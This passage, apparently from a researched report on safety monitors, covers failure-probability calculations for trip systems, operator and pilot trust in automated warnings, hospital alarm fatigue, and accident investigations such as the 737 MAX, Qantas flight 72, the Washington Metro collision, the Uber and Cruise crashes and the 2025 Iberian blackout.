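Most of the 0.0044 usually comes from the equipment out in the plant. In an invented but typical split, the sensor might contribute 0.0013, the logic unit 0.0002 and the valve 0.0028, so a better logic unit would barely improve the system.

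The formula also assumes that the yearly test finds every dangerous failure. A technician who only checks that the valve moves may not discover that it leaks when closed. If the test finds 70 per cent of dangerous failures and the rest go undetected until an overhaul every ten years, the average rises to 0.016, nearly four times as high. With the same parts, the system then qualifies only for level 1.

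Multiplying by the demand rate works only if demands are rare. If the same reactor needed its safety system every week, the formula would give 0.23 hazardous events a year. But the system fails only about 0.009 times a year, and the first demand after each failure would reveal it, so hazardous events cannot outnumber failures. For systems in frequent or continuous use, the standards therefore limit dangerous failures per hour.

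### Two channels or three

A plant can install several channels, each able to detect the danger, and combine their votes. With one-out-of-two voting, the system trips if either channel signals danger, so it misses a demand only if both have failed. The probability that both have failed at time t is (λt)², and its average between tests is (λT)²/3. With two-out-of-three voting, at least two channels must signal danger. The system misses a demand if any of the three possible pairs has failed, so the average is three times as high, (λT)².

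One-out-of-two voting causes more false shutdowns than two-out-of-three voting. A false trip in either of its channels shuts down the plant, so false shutdowns are about twice as frequent as with a single channel. With two-out-of-three voting, a false shutdown happens only if a second channel trips falsely before a technician has repaired the first.

These formulas assume that the channels fail independently, which is seldom true. Two sensors may come from the same batch, freeze on the same night, or be set to the wrong limit by the same technician. Engineers allow for this with a beta factor, the share of failures that disable all the channels at once. These shared failures add βλT/2 to the chance of a missed trip, however many channels there are.

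The table uses the failure rate and yearly test from before. It also assumes that each channel trips falsely once every ten years, that repairs take a day, and, where stated, that 5 per cent of both kinds of failure are shared:

| Voting | Chance of missing a demand, independent channels | With 5% shared failures | False trips per year, independent channels | With 5% shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
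| One channel | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One out of two | 0.000026 | 0.00024 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Two out of three | 0.000077 | 0.00029 | 0.0002 | 0.005 |

If the channels were independent, adding a second would make the system about 170 times less likely to miss a demand. If 5 per cent of failures are shared, it makes a miss only about 18 times less likely, and shared failures cause more than 90 per cent of the remaining missed trips. A third or fourth identical channel would hardly help. Using a different type of sensor, or having different people maintain the channels at different times, would help more because it reduces shared failures.

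Shared failures also explain why so many plants pay for a third channel. If shared failures are ignored, one-out-of-two voting misses a third as many demands as two-out-of-three voting. When they are included, the two arrangements prevent accidents almost equally well, but two-out-of-three voting causes about one-fortieth as many false trips.

The gain also shrinks if the channels share a single part. In the split above, a second sensor would reduce the chance of a missed demand only from 0.0044 to about 0.0031, because both channels would still depend on one valve.

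### Two circuit breakers at Salem

The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had a one-out-of-two arrangement for shutting down its reactor. The power that held the control rods above the core passed through two circuit breakers, and opening either one would drop the rods and stop the chain reaction. If each breaker had failed independently on one demand in 1,000, both would have failed together on one demand in a million.

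On 25 February 1983, both breakers failed to open when the protection system ordered a trip. Operators noticed and shut down the reactor by hand less than half a minute later. Investigators found that the breakers had also failed three days earlier, but an operator had ordered a manual trip at almost the same moment as the automatic one, which hid the failure. In both breakers, the small mechanism that should have released the latch had stuck after poor maintenance and lubrication.

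The manual command worked because it also energised a second, different release mechanism in each breaker. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later required plants with such breakers to connect the automatic signal to that mechanism as well. This was a better remedy than adding a third breaker of the same type, which the same maintenance staff would probably have neglected too.

### How much credit an operator gets

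At Salem, people intervened successfully when the automatic system failed. Engineers nevertheless usually assume that an operator responding to an alarm will fail on at least one demand in ten. Under IEC 61511, a plant cannot claim a better figure for an alarm that runs through the ordinary control system. For the reactor with one demand every ten years, relying on an alarm would mean a hazardous event about once a century, compared with once in 2,300 years for the automatic trip.

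Time is one reason. The handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US nuclear regulator in 1983 gives a standard set of estimates for how often a control room crew will fail to diagnose an abnormal event:

| Time available for diagnosis | Estimated chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 |

By these estimates, an operator with half an hour to respond can be more reliable than the trip system in the example, while one with only a minute is no use. The Salem operators did better than the estimates, but they had several indications that something was wrong and only one simple action to take. The estimates rest largely on expert judgement, and real crews vary, so the steep improvement after ten minutes is less certain than the general pattern that operators are more reliable when they have more time.

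A plant upset can also set off dozens of alarms together, leaving the operator to work out which one matters. If the operator caused the upset by misunderstanding the process, the same misunderstanding may lead them to misread the alarm. An automatic trip responds to one measurement with one action, so engineers can test the whole sequence every year, which they cannot do with an operator's response to a real emergency.

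An alarm can still add protection to an automatic trip if the two are separate. If the operator fails on one demand in ten and the trip fails on 0.44 per cent of demands, both fail on 0.044 per cent. If the alarm and trip share a pressure sensor, a failed sensor disables both, and the combined figure rises to about 0.16 per cent. The alarm then reduces the chance of failure by a factor of less than three instead of ten. Designers can easily miss this because the control room screen may show the alarm and the trip as separate safeguards.

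### Reactor trips

Nuclear plants have kept careful records of their trips, partly because each one is expensive. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that stays off for a day loses 24,000 megawatt-hours of output, worth about a million dollars at $40 per megawatt-hour. In 1980, a typical US reactor tripped automatically about seven times. By the end of the 1990s, the average was below one a year.

Most of these trips were responses to real disturbances rather than false sensor readings. The disturbances were typically in the turbine, the electrical equipment or the pumps that feed water to the steam generators. The reactor reached a limit and the protection system shut it down as designed, although in many cases the core was still a long way from damage. Plants reduced such trips largely by making the ordinary equipment more reliable, for example with better control of the feedwater. This improves on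 the usual trade-off because the protection system has to act less often without being made less sensitive.

Truly spurious trips come from faulty instruments, electrical noise and mistakes during tests. Testing also makes a trip from a false signal more likely. Many reactors measure each important quantity with four channels and shut down when any two signal a trip. To test one channel, technicians may put it in the tripped state, and a false signal from any of the other three will then shut down the reactor. If technicians test each channel for four hours every month, the reactor spends 192 hours a year in this vulnerable state for each quantity. If each channel gives a false signal once in ten years, the result is about 0.007 false trips a year per quantity, or 0.13 for 20 quantities. That is one every seven or eight years, not counting technicians' mistakes.

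Testing every three months would cut this to one every 23 years. It would also triple T in the formula for missed trips, so a hidden failure would last three times as long on average. In the 1980s, US regulators let many plants make this change for their sensor channels, after the industry argued that monthly tests caused needless trips and brought too little benefit.

A needless trip also carries some risk. A reactor that has just shut down still produces about 6 or 7 per cent of its full-power heat from radioactive decay, so pumps have to keep cooling it. The sudden change in temperature also stresses the metal. The grid has to replace the lost power at once, and losing many power stations in quick succession can bring it down, as happened in Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

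### When the calculation and the field disagree

A manufacturer's failure rate for a valve may come from an analysis of the parts or from tests on a clean bench, but in the plant the valve may stand still for a year in hot, dirty or corrosive fluid. Published rates for apparently similar valves can therefore differ by a factor of ten, which is enough to move a system from one safety integrity level to the next. Since its 2016 edition, IEC 61511 has required plants to base their figures on experience with similar devices in similar conditions.

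Offshore oil and gas installations in Norway test their safety valves regularly and report failures to the regulator. Their blowdown valves, which release pressure in an emergency, have repeatedly failed more often than the industry norm of one test in 200. Engineers can use these reports to correct their next calculations. A plant that keeps only the manufacturer's certificate cannot tell whether its assumed failure rate is too low.

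One plant's record can rarely confirm a reliability figure quickly. A company needs about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a valve fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. A plant with 50 identical valves would take almost seven years to collect those hours, and even then the result would hold only if the yearly tests could find the failures. No plant will ever see enough demands to check whether two channels fail together only once in 40,000 demands. Companies can pool their records, as the nuclear industry does, but they then have to assume that one plant's maintenance is as good as another's, and at Salem the maintenance failed.

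The failure rates also leave out design errors. A logic unit set to the wrong pressure limit will fail on every demand, however reliable its parts, and it will pass the yearly test if the technician checks it against the same wrong limit. IEC 61508 deals with such errors through requirements on how engineers specify, write and review the system, because they have no failure rate to put into the formula. A plant can therefore meet level 3 on paper while its safety system enforces the wrong limit, a practical example of the dispute over failures and constraints in hazard analysis.

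## Surveys and observations of operators who ignore, trust or switch off monitors

A warning helps only if the operator acts on it, and operators can switch off many monitors that intervene automatically. Researchers have asked pilots how they treat their monitors, checked which systems drivers leave on, and filmed nurses responding to alarms.

### How fighter pilots came to accept Auto GCAS

Pilots fiercely resisted Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic pull-up system, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation for air safety investigators. Some of the reasons had little to do with how well it worked. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied 15 test pilots who had flown the system during its development. Some thought it would help their colleagues but that they were too good to need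 it themselves. Some decision makers also believed that good pilots don't crash. After one crash, a rumour spread that the system did not work, although the aircraft did not have it.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues' *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), which draws on the same group of test pilots, reports that they trusted the system mainly because of its record of avoiding false pull-ups. The pilots also liked the manoeuvre because it matched their training, and they had seen it work repeatedly in tests. The display helped them anticipate it by showing two arrowheads that move towards each other and meet when the pull-up begins.

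Pilots may also have been more willing to try the system because they could switch it off, but the researchers did not measure this.

Niedober, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* that eleven of the test pilots marked on a graph how much they trusted the system and how capable they thought it was. These pilots tended to start with less trust than the system's capability warranted and to end with only slightly less than it warranted. In the same study, 65 per cent of the test pilots and 80 per cent of the engineers were comfortable with a system that does the whole job and then tells the operator.

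These people had helped to develop the system, so they may have been unusually favourable. A later online survey reached 142 operational F-16 pilots, but only about 12 per cent had experienced an activation. The other 125 or so judged the system mainly from training, other pilots' stories and uneventful flights. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* finds from this survey that pilots who considered the system useful were much more likely to use it. A single survey cannot show which came first, since pilots who leave a system on may also come to see it as useful.

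*AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes an Air Force plan to interview operational pilots over four years, starting with visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year's results. Pilots generally received Auto-GCAS well, and news of lives saved increased their trust. When it malfunctioned, they tended to blame the hardware. That probably protected the system's reputation, because mechanics can replace a faulty part, while doubts about when the system intervenes would apply to every activation.

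### Why airline pilots disregard TCAS

Distrust is a much less common reason for disregarding TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners. *TCAS RA not Followed* (EUROCONTROL, 2017) reports on a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and IATA, covering the previous five years. Of these pilots, 1,387 recalled at least one resolution advisory, the instruction to climb, descend or level off. Of the 1,321 who continued with the survey, 194 (14.7 per cent) recalled at least one that they could not follow or did not follow precisely.

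Some pilots had received several advisories, so the share of advisories not followed differs from the share of pilots. EUROCONTROL estimates that the pilots had received at least 2,048 advisories and had not followed about 229 of them, or 11 per cent. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a EUROCONTROL leaflet about the survey, mistakenly gives the share of pilots, 15 per cent, as the share of advisories.

The survey received 131 answers about why pilots had not followed an advisory. These were the most common, along with distrust:

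| Reason | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| The crew had the other aircraft in sight or were avoiding it visually | 45% |
| The advisory ended before they could respond | 15% |
| They were close to the ground | 11% |
| They did not trust TCAS | 5% |

EUROCONTROL considers that up to 38 per cent of the cases may have been legitimate. This estimate is generous because it includes the six pilots who said they did not trust TCAS. Without them, the figure is 34 per cent.

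Seeing the other aircraft is not a legitimate reason to ignore a TCAS instruction. The crew may be looking at the wrong aircraft, or the one they see may be about to manoeuvre on its own TCAS instruction. *TCAS RA Survey* describes an encounter between two Boeing 757s in November 2011. A Finnair crew continued to descend despite an instruction to climb, and reported keeping the other aircraft in sight throughout. The other crew had started to descend as instructed, and TCAS then had to switch its instruction to a climb.

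Crews disregarded advisories most often near the ground. Of the advisories they did not follow, 46 per cent came below 3,000 feet, compared with 13 per cent of those they followed. Among pilots who had not followed an advisory, 58 per cent knew beforehand when a simulator exercise would include one, compared with 46 per cent of the others. EUROCONTROL infers that surprise exercises prepare pilots better. That is plausible, but airlines that run surprise exercises may also train crews better in other ways.

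### Why radar shows more errors than pilots report

The radar study by Michalski and Drozdowski found many more incorrect responses than the survey, even by the more lenient of its two methods. The survey column below applies the pilots' descriptions of what they did to the estimated 11 per cent of advisories not followed:

| Response | Survey: share of all advisories | Radar after eight seconds, lenient method |
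|---|---|---|
| No manoeuvre | 5% | 9% |
| Too weak | 4% | 31% |
| Excessive | 1.5% | 4% |
| Opposite direction | 0.6% | 1% |
| Total | 11% | 45% |

Weak responses account for about four-fifths of the gap. A pilot who climbed too slowly may honestly remember following the instruction, since few pilots would know how fast they were climbing eight seconds after it began.

Pilots also report fewer cases of not responding at all than the radar shows. They may be reluctant to admit breaking a rule, and 28 per cent of those who recalled not following an advisory did not say how many times this happened. Pilots also cannot report advisories they did not notice. The two studies cover different flights too, since the survey was worldwide and the radar covered only the busiest part of Europe.

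Earlier estimates of how many advisories pilots did not follow ranged from 1 to 35 per cent, depending on the method. According to EUROCONTROL, the lowest came from searching incident databases for key words, which would miss unreported cases. The highest counted every response at the wrong vertical speed as not following the advisory.

The survey is therefore better evidence of why crews choose to disregard TCAS than of how well they follow its instructions. To learn how well crews follow them, airlines need data from their own aircraft. IATA planned to add the lenient measure to its flight-data service for airlines in 2025.

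### What drivers leave switched on

Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety inspected nearly 1,000 cars that owners had brought to dealerships in 2016, so the results did not depend on owners' memory. Systems that warn of a collision ahead or brake to prevent it were on in 93 per cent of the cars that had them, but lane systems were on in only 51 per cent.

The likely reason is that lane systems bother drivers more often. A driver may go months without a collision warning, but a lane system can respond every time the driver changes lanes without signalling or moves over to give a cyclist room.

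The 51 per cent figure is now out of date, as more recent checks by the institute found lane systems switched on in a large majority of cars. Newer systems often steer gently instead of beeping, and many switch back on when the car starts. The European Union requires emergency lane keeping and automatic braking in new cars to do this, so a driver who dislikes them has to turn them off on every trip.

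Crash statistics show a small reduction in crashes for cars fitted with lane keeping, but they count these cars whether or not the system was on. If nearly everyone leaves it on, drivers switching it off cannot explain why the reduction is small, and the system itself probably prevents few crashes.

### Alarm loads in hospitals and control rooms

Hospital staff cannot simply switch off most patient monitors, but they can respond late to alarms. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, most of them only shown on a screen. There were 187 audible alarms per bed per day, so a nurse looking after two patients would hear one about every four minutes. The researchers judged 89 per cent of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms they examined to be false.

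In a 2015 study, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed care at a children's hospital to see which alarms needed a response. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 87 per cent in intensive care and 99 per cent on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had received many alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. The nurses' workload could explain part of the delay, because a patient who sets off many alarms may also need more care.

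In a second study, published in 2017, the team filmed 100 children on a ward. Only about 0.5 per cent of the 11,745 alarms needed action, and nurses typically took about ten minutes to respond. They were not necessarily careless, since a nurse who ran to every alarm would have had little time for anything else, but a ten-minute delay is dangerous when a child has stopped breathing.

Control rooms have a similar problem, and bursts of alarms make it worse. Industry guidance recommends an average of no more than about one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation. In the 11 minutes before an explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to read, diagnose and act on them, however much they trust them.

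### Why most alarms are false when emergencies are rare

A monitor can be quite accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Let p be the share of hours in which a patient has an emergency, d the chance that the monitor detects it, and f the chance of a false alarm in an hour without one. The share of alarms that are real is:

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one hour in 1,000 includes an emergency, and a monitor detects 95 per cent of emergencies and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of other hours. In 10,000 hours, it would detect an average of 9.5 of the 10 emergencies and give about 500 false alarms, so only 1.9 per cent of its alarms would be real.

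Better detection would hardly help, since the share of real alarms would rise to only 2 per cent even if the monitor caught every emergency. To make half the alarms real, the designers would have to cut false alarms from one hour in 20 to about one in 1,000. The same calculation may explain why more alarms needed action in intensive care, where emergencies are more common, than on the ward.

People respond to alarms more often when more of them are genuine. James Bliss and colleagues (1995) gave students a task with alarms that were genuine 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. Most students' response rates roughly matched the percentage of alarms that were genuine.

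If nurses did the same, they would respond promptly to only 1.9 per cent of the 9.5 detected emergencies, or about 0.2 emergencies. A less sensitive monitor might detect only 8 of the 10 emergencies but give 10 false alarms instead of 500. About 44 per cent of its alarms would be real, so the nurses would respond promptly to about 3.6 emergencies. The difference would be smaller in practice because real nurses also look at the type of alarm and know their patients, but a monitor that misses more emergencies can still save more people if nurses believe its alarms.

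Perceived false alarms are a concern in aviation too. Olszta and Olson studied 36,689 TCAS advisories around US airports because some aviation organisations wanted fewer of them where aircraft were already safely separated.

### Relying on the monitor too much

Operators who trust a monitor may stop watching for the danger themselves. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) tested this with students in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that prompted them to respond to events, but it missed a few. Students with the aid caught 59 per cent of the missed events, which their instruments still showed, while students without it caught 97 per cent.

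An aid can lose most of its benefit if operators miss many of the events it fails to flag. If it prompts the operator for 94 per cent of events, and the operator handles all of those but only 59 per cent of the rest, the total handled is 97.5 per cent, barely more than the 97 per cent achieved without the aid. However, the participants were students with nothing at stake, and professional pilots may check their instruments more carefully.

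There is less evidence from real aircraft. Three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that Auto GCAS would change how they flew, and one said he was more comfortable flying lower with it. Some pilots worried that others would use the display cue to judge how close they could get to the ground. Test pilots disagreed about whether it should be on by default. Ho and colleagues later found that it could also change how operational pilots fly.

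Over-reliance does not seem to cancel out the benefit of automatic braking in cars. Any extra rear-end crashes caused by drivers paying less attention are already included in the crash statistics, which still show a large reduction. Some of the pilots saved by Auto GCAS may have been flying lower because they had the system, which a count of saves does not measure.

Flight recorders could show whether the same pilots, on the same training routes, flew closer to the ground after the Air Force installed the system. More interviews would not settle the question, because pilots may not notice that they now fly lower, or may not want to admit it.

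## Accidents in which a monitor failed, was disabled or caused harm

Official investigations show how monitors fail in far more detail than crash statistics can. A monitor can act on false data, miss the hazard, or be switched off. It can also put the system into an unsafe state, or protect one part of the system in a way that causes the rest to fail.

### False data on the Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft stalls, or loses lift, if its angle of attack (the angle at which its wings meet the air) is too steep. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which made its nose rise more easily at high angles of attack. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Boeing intended MCAS to make the MAX handle like older 737s and did not regard it as stall protection.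 But it worked like a safety monitor, because it tracked the angle of attack and moved the controls itself when the angle passed a threshold.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a misaligned angle-of-attack sensor, as Bellamy (2019) recounts from the Indonesian investigators' final report. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was not close to a stall. The captain used a switch on the control column to bring the nose back up, but five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. After more than 20 activations, the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* describes a similar malfunction that killed 157 people in Ethiopia less than five months later.

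The US aviation regulator's final review, FAA (2020), identifies three flaws in MCAS. It relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two. It reset itself, so it kept repeating its command while that sensor's reading stayed high. It could also move the tail too far.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds and could counter MCAS by pulling back on the control column. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reports that crews took about eight seconds. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS could move the tail 0.8 degrees in three seconds and 2.2 degrees in eight. In a simulator test after the crash, two uncorrected activations made the column too heavy to move.

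Pilots could also stop MCAS by cutting the power to the tail's electric motor. A crew flying the same Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash did this and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew did it too, but they were flying too fast to turn the hand wheel that moves the tail when the motor is off. The power then came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. An override is of little use if the operator can't find it before the monitor makes the aircraft unflyable.

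Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019 and required a redesign. According to Boeing's *737 Updates*, MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once, and never moves the tail further than a pilot can counteract with the control column. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* also describes a new alert that warns pilots when the sensors disagree. If they do, the software cannot determine which one is wrong, so it turns MCAS off. This is reasonable because pilots can fly the MAX safely without MCAS.

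### Why Qantas flight 72 did not crash

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its flight control computers suddenly pitched it nose down. Like MCAS, they were responding to false angle-of-attack data. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, explains how this happened even though the aircraft had three units measuring the angle.

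For most quantities, the computers used the middle of the three readings. For the angle of attack, they used the average of units 1 and 2, because of the sensors' positions on the aircraft, and checked it against unit 3. If unit 1 or 2 suddenly deviated from the others, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted whatever reading came next.

That day, unit 1 began to send brief false readings, and two of them arrived with exactly the wrong timing:

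1. A false reading from unit 1 made the computers hold the last good value, 2.3 degrees, for 1.2 seconds.
2. When the hold ended, unit 1 was sending another false reading, of 50.6 degrees.
3. The computers averaged this with unit 2's reading of 2.3 degrees and got about 26 degrees.
4. They treated this as an approaching stall and pushed the nose down.

For most other quantities, the computers used the middle of three readings. Doing the same here would have excluded the false reading, because the middle one would have stayed close to 2.3 degrees.

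The pitch-down threw people without seat belts against the ceiling. It injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. A milder pitch-down followed almost three minutes later. But the aircraft lost only 690 feet in the worse of the two, and the crew landed it safely. The difference from the MAX lay mainly in how much the computers could do on false data:

| | Boeing 737 MAX | Qantas flight 72 |
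|---|---|---|
| Sensors consulted | One | Three, but with a gap in the check |
| Length of each command | Up to about nine seconds | About two seconds |
| Repetition | As long as the reading stayed high | Twice, after which the computers dropped to a simpler mode |
| Height above the surface | A few thousand feet | 37,000 feet |

The 10-degree movement of the tail's control surfaces was close to the most that the A330's protection could command. Each computer had two channels that calculated the command separately. The channels sampled the false readings at slightly different times, so their results differed, and the computers registered faults and gave up control one after another. After the second pitch-down, the aircraft was in a mode without its full stall protection.

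The aircraft's height helped, but the ATSB considers it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused a crash even at low altitude. One of the two protective functions does not operate at approach speeds, and the other waits longer before acting below 500 feet. In simulations just above that height, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing. The captain of flight 72 promptly pulled back on the stick, which limited the loss of height, but the stick had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. During that time, the built-in limits protected the aircraft.

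Airbus first gave crews a procedure for switching off a faulty unit. When the same fault appeared on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched the unit off after 28 seconds and nothing further happened. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm. The company's original safety analysis had considered the hazard of a false high angle leading to a pitch-down, but not this sequence of readings. Engineers had introduced the flaw when they rewrote the algorithm to fix a different problem found in flight tests.

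### The train that disappeared from the Washington Metro

The Washington Metro's train control system keeps trains apart by sending each one a speed command. It locates trains with track circuits, in which a transmitter sends a signal along a section of rail to a receiver. A train's wheels and axles divert the signal, and the system treats the section as occupied when the receiver gets no signal. A broken wire also keeps the signal from reaching the receiver, so this fault causes the system to stop trains rather than fail to detect them.

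On 22 June 2009, a stray signal made a section of track near Fort Totten station in Washington appear empty while a train was standing in it. According to Metro Magazine's *NTSB* (2009), the signal came from a transmitter, mimicked a valid signal and reached the receiver without passing through the rails. Tyson (2010) writes that the train control system directed the train behind to advance at full speed. The resulting collision killed nine people, including the driver of the moving train, and sent 52 to hospital, according to the US accident investigator's report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (NTSB, 2010).

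The system was not supposed to send any train a speed command that would take it into an occupied section. It enforced this rule for every train it could detect, so better braking calculations would have made no difference.

After two near-collisions at Rosslyn station in 2005, Metro's engineers devised a test for circuits that could fail to detect trains, but Metro did not adopt it across the network. According to investigators' findings reproduced in *NTSB hearing on Ft Totten*, this test could have identified the fault in the Fort Totten circuit. Workers who installed new equipment on that circuit five days before the crash would also have found the problem if they had followed Metro's ordinary checking procedure.

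Hersman, who chaired the NTSB, told Congress that the board had made 23 recommendations. Metro's drivers went back to controlling the trains by hand, and Metro replaced the faulty type of circuit module. Within weeks of the crash, the investigators had also asked Metro for software that would raise an alarm when a train vanished from the data. Such a check needs no new sensors, because a train cannot leave the track between two stations. The circuit had been failing to detect trains since the work on 17 June, so an alarm could have exposed the fault days before the collision.

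### Monitors switched off in Tempe

In March 2018, Uber was testing a self-driving system in Tempe, Arizona, on a Volvo that came with its own collision warning and automatic braking. Both Volvo systems were inactive whenever Uber's computer was driving. A single human operator in the driver's seat was the last safeguard against hitting someone in the road.

One evening, the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour towards Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors detected her about six seconds before impact, when she was more than 100 metres ahead. A car braking at 8 m/s² from that speed needs 23 metres to stop. But the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and its prediction of her path kept changing. It did not determine that emergency braking was necessary until a little over a second before impact.

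Even then, the car did not brake hard. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's engineers had added a feature called action suppression, which held back emergency manoeuvres for one second so that the car would not react violently to false alarms. The operator began braking after the car had hit Herzberg, who died of her injuries.

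If the car had started emergency braking 1.2 seconds before impact, and the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to respond, it would have hit Herzberg at about 8 metres per second instead of about 17. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own system switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the results are plausible because Herzberg was crossing an open road and the car had several seconds to respond.

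NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone. The NTSB also criticised Uber for supervising its operators weakly and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when they rarely need to intervene. It also told the US Senate that Uber had removed a layer of protection by deactivating Volvo's systems without fully replacing their functions.

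Uber's engineers addressed the real problem of false braking by delaying every emergency response, including the correct ones, and relied on a person who could not be expected to take over within a second. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, kept Volvo's braking active while its own computer drove, and put a second person back in each test car.

### When stopping or pulling over is dangerous

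A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so its designers choose what it should do when something goes wrong. Usually it stops where it is or pulls over.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Cruise says that the car then classified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet. The woman was trapped underneath. She survived, but Fortune (2024) reports that the dragging caused severe injuries.

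The Cruise car's software classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over while a person was underneath it. Pulling over is often sensible after a side impact, because a car standing in a traffic lane may be hit again. But the software lacked a rule that a car must not move after hitting a person until something or someone has established that nobody is underneath. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their software so that they would stay where they were after a similar collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

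Most of the public account comes from a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The report includes a second-by-second analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Cruise had an interest in how the report described its conduct, but little to gain from inventing such an embarrassing technical error.

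An automated vehicle can also cause problems by stopping to wait for confirmation. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and turned off traffic signals across the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

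Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose that 500 cars normally ask for help once every ten hours each, and that each request takes a member of staff 30 seconds. One person can handle the resulting 50 requests an hour. Now suppose that a power cut makes each car ask after every ten minutes of driving. Ten staff could answer 1,200 requests an hour, or one per car every 25 minutes. Each car would then drive for ten minutes and stand still for 15, so about 300 of the 500 would be stationary at any moment.

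Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the company also planned to update its software so the cars would cross dark intersections more decisively, and to improve its emergency procedures. The stopped cars caused no deaths, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that hundreds of them could block emergency vehicles after an earthquake or during a fire.

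These incidents show how hard it is to define a safe state for a machine that shares its surroundings with others. At Elstow, a stopped train was still in danger from the train behind it. A car parked at the kerb is safe for its passengers, but driving it there may endanger someone underneath. Hundreds of cars waiting at intersections can close a district, even though one would only be a nuisance. Designers therefore have to check how the machine reaches the safe state as well as the state itself, and consider what happens if a whole fleet enters it at once.

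Designers also have to decide how a machine should choose between several fallbacks. The Cruise car could have stayed where it was, but only if it had recognised that a person was underneath, which it failed to do. A simple default, such as staying still after any contact with a person, doesn't require that diagnosis. It will sometimes leave a car in a bad place, such as on a railway crossing, so remote staff need a way to move it. The San Francisco power cut showed that remote staff may not be available when many cars need them at once.

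### Safe power plants and a failed grid

A power plant protects itself by automatically disconnecting from the grid when the voltage becomes high enough to damage its equipment. On 28 April 2025, so many plants in Spain did this within half a minute that the grid collapsed across mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a summary of the official investigation from the association of European grid operators, calls it the first blackout of its kind in Europe. The blackout left more than 50 million people without power, some for as long as 16 hours.

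Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth in the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and many Spanish plants were doing so. Each plant that disconnected therefore raised the voltage for the rest, and some of those then reached their own limits:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects plants producing 355 megawatts |
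| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

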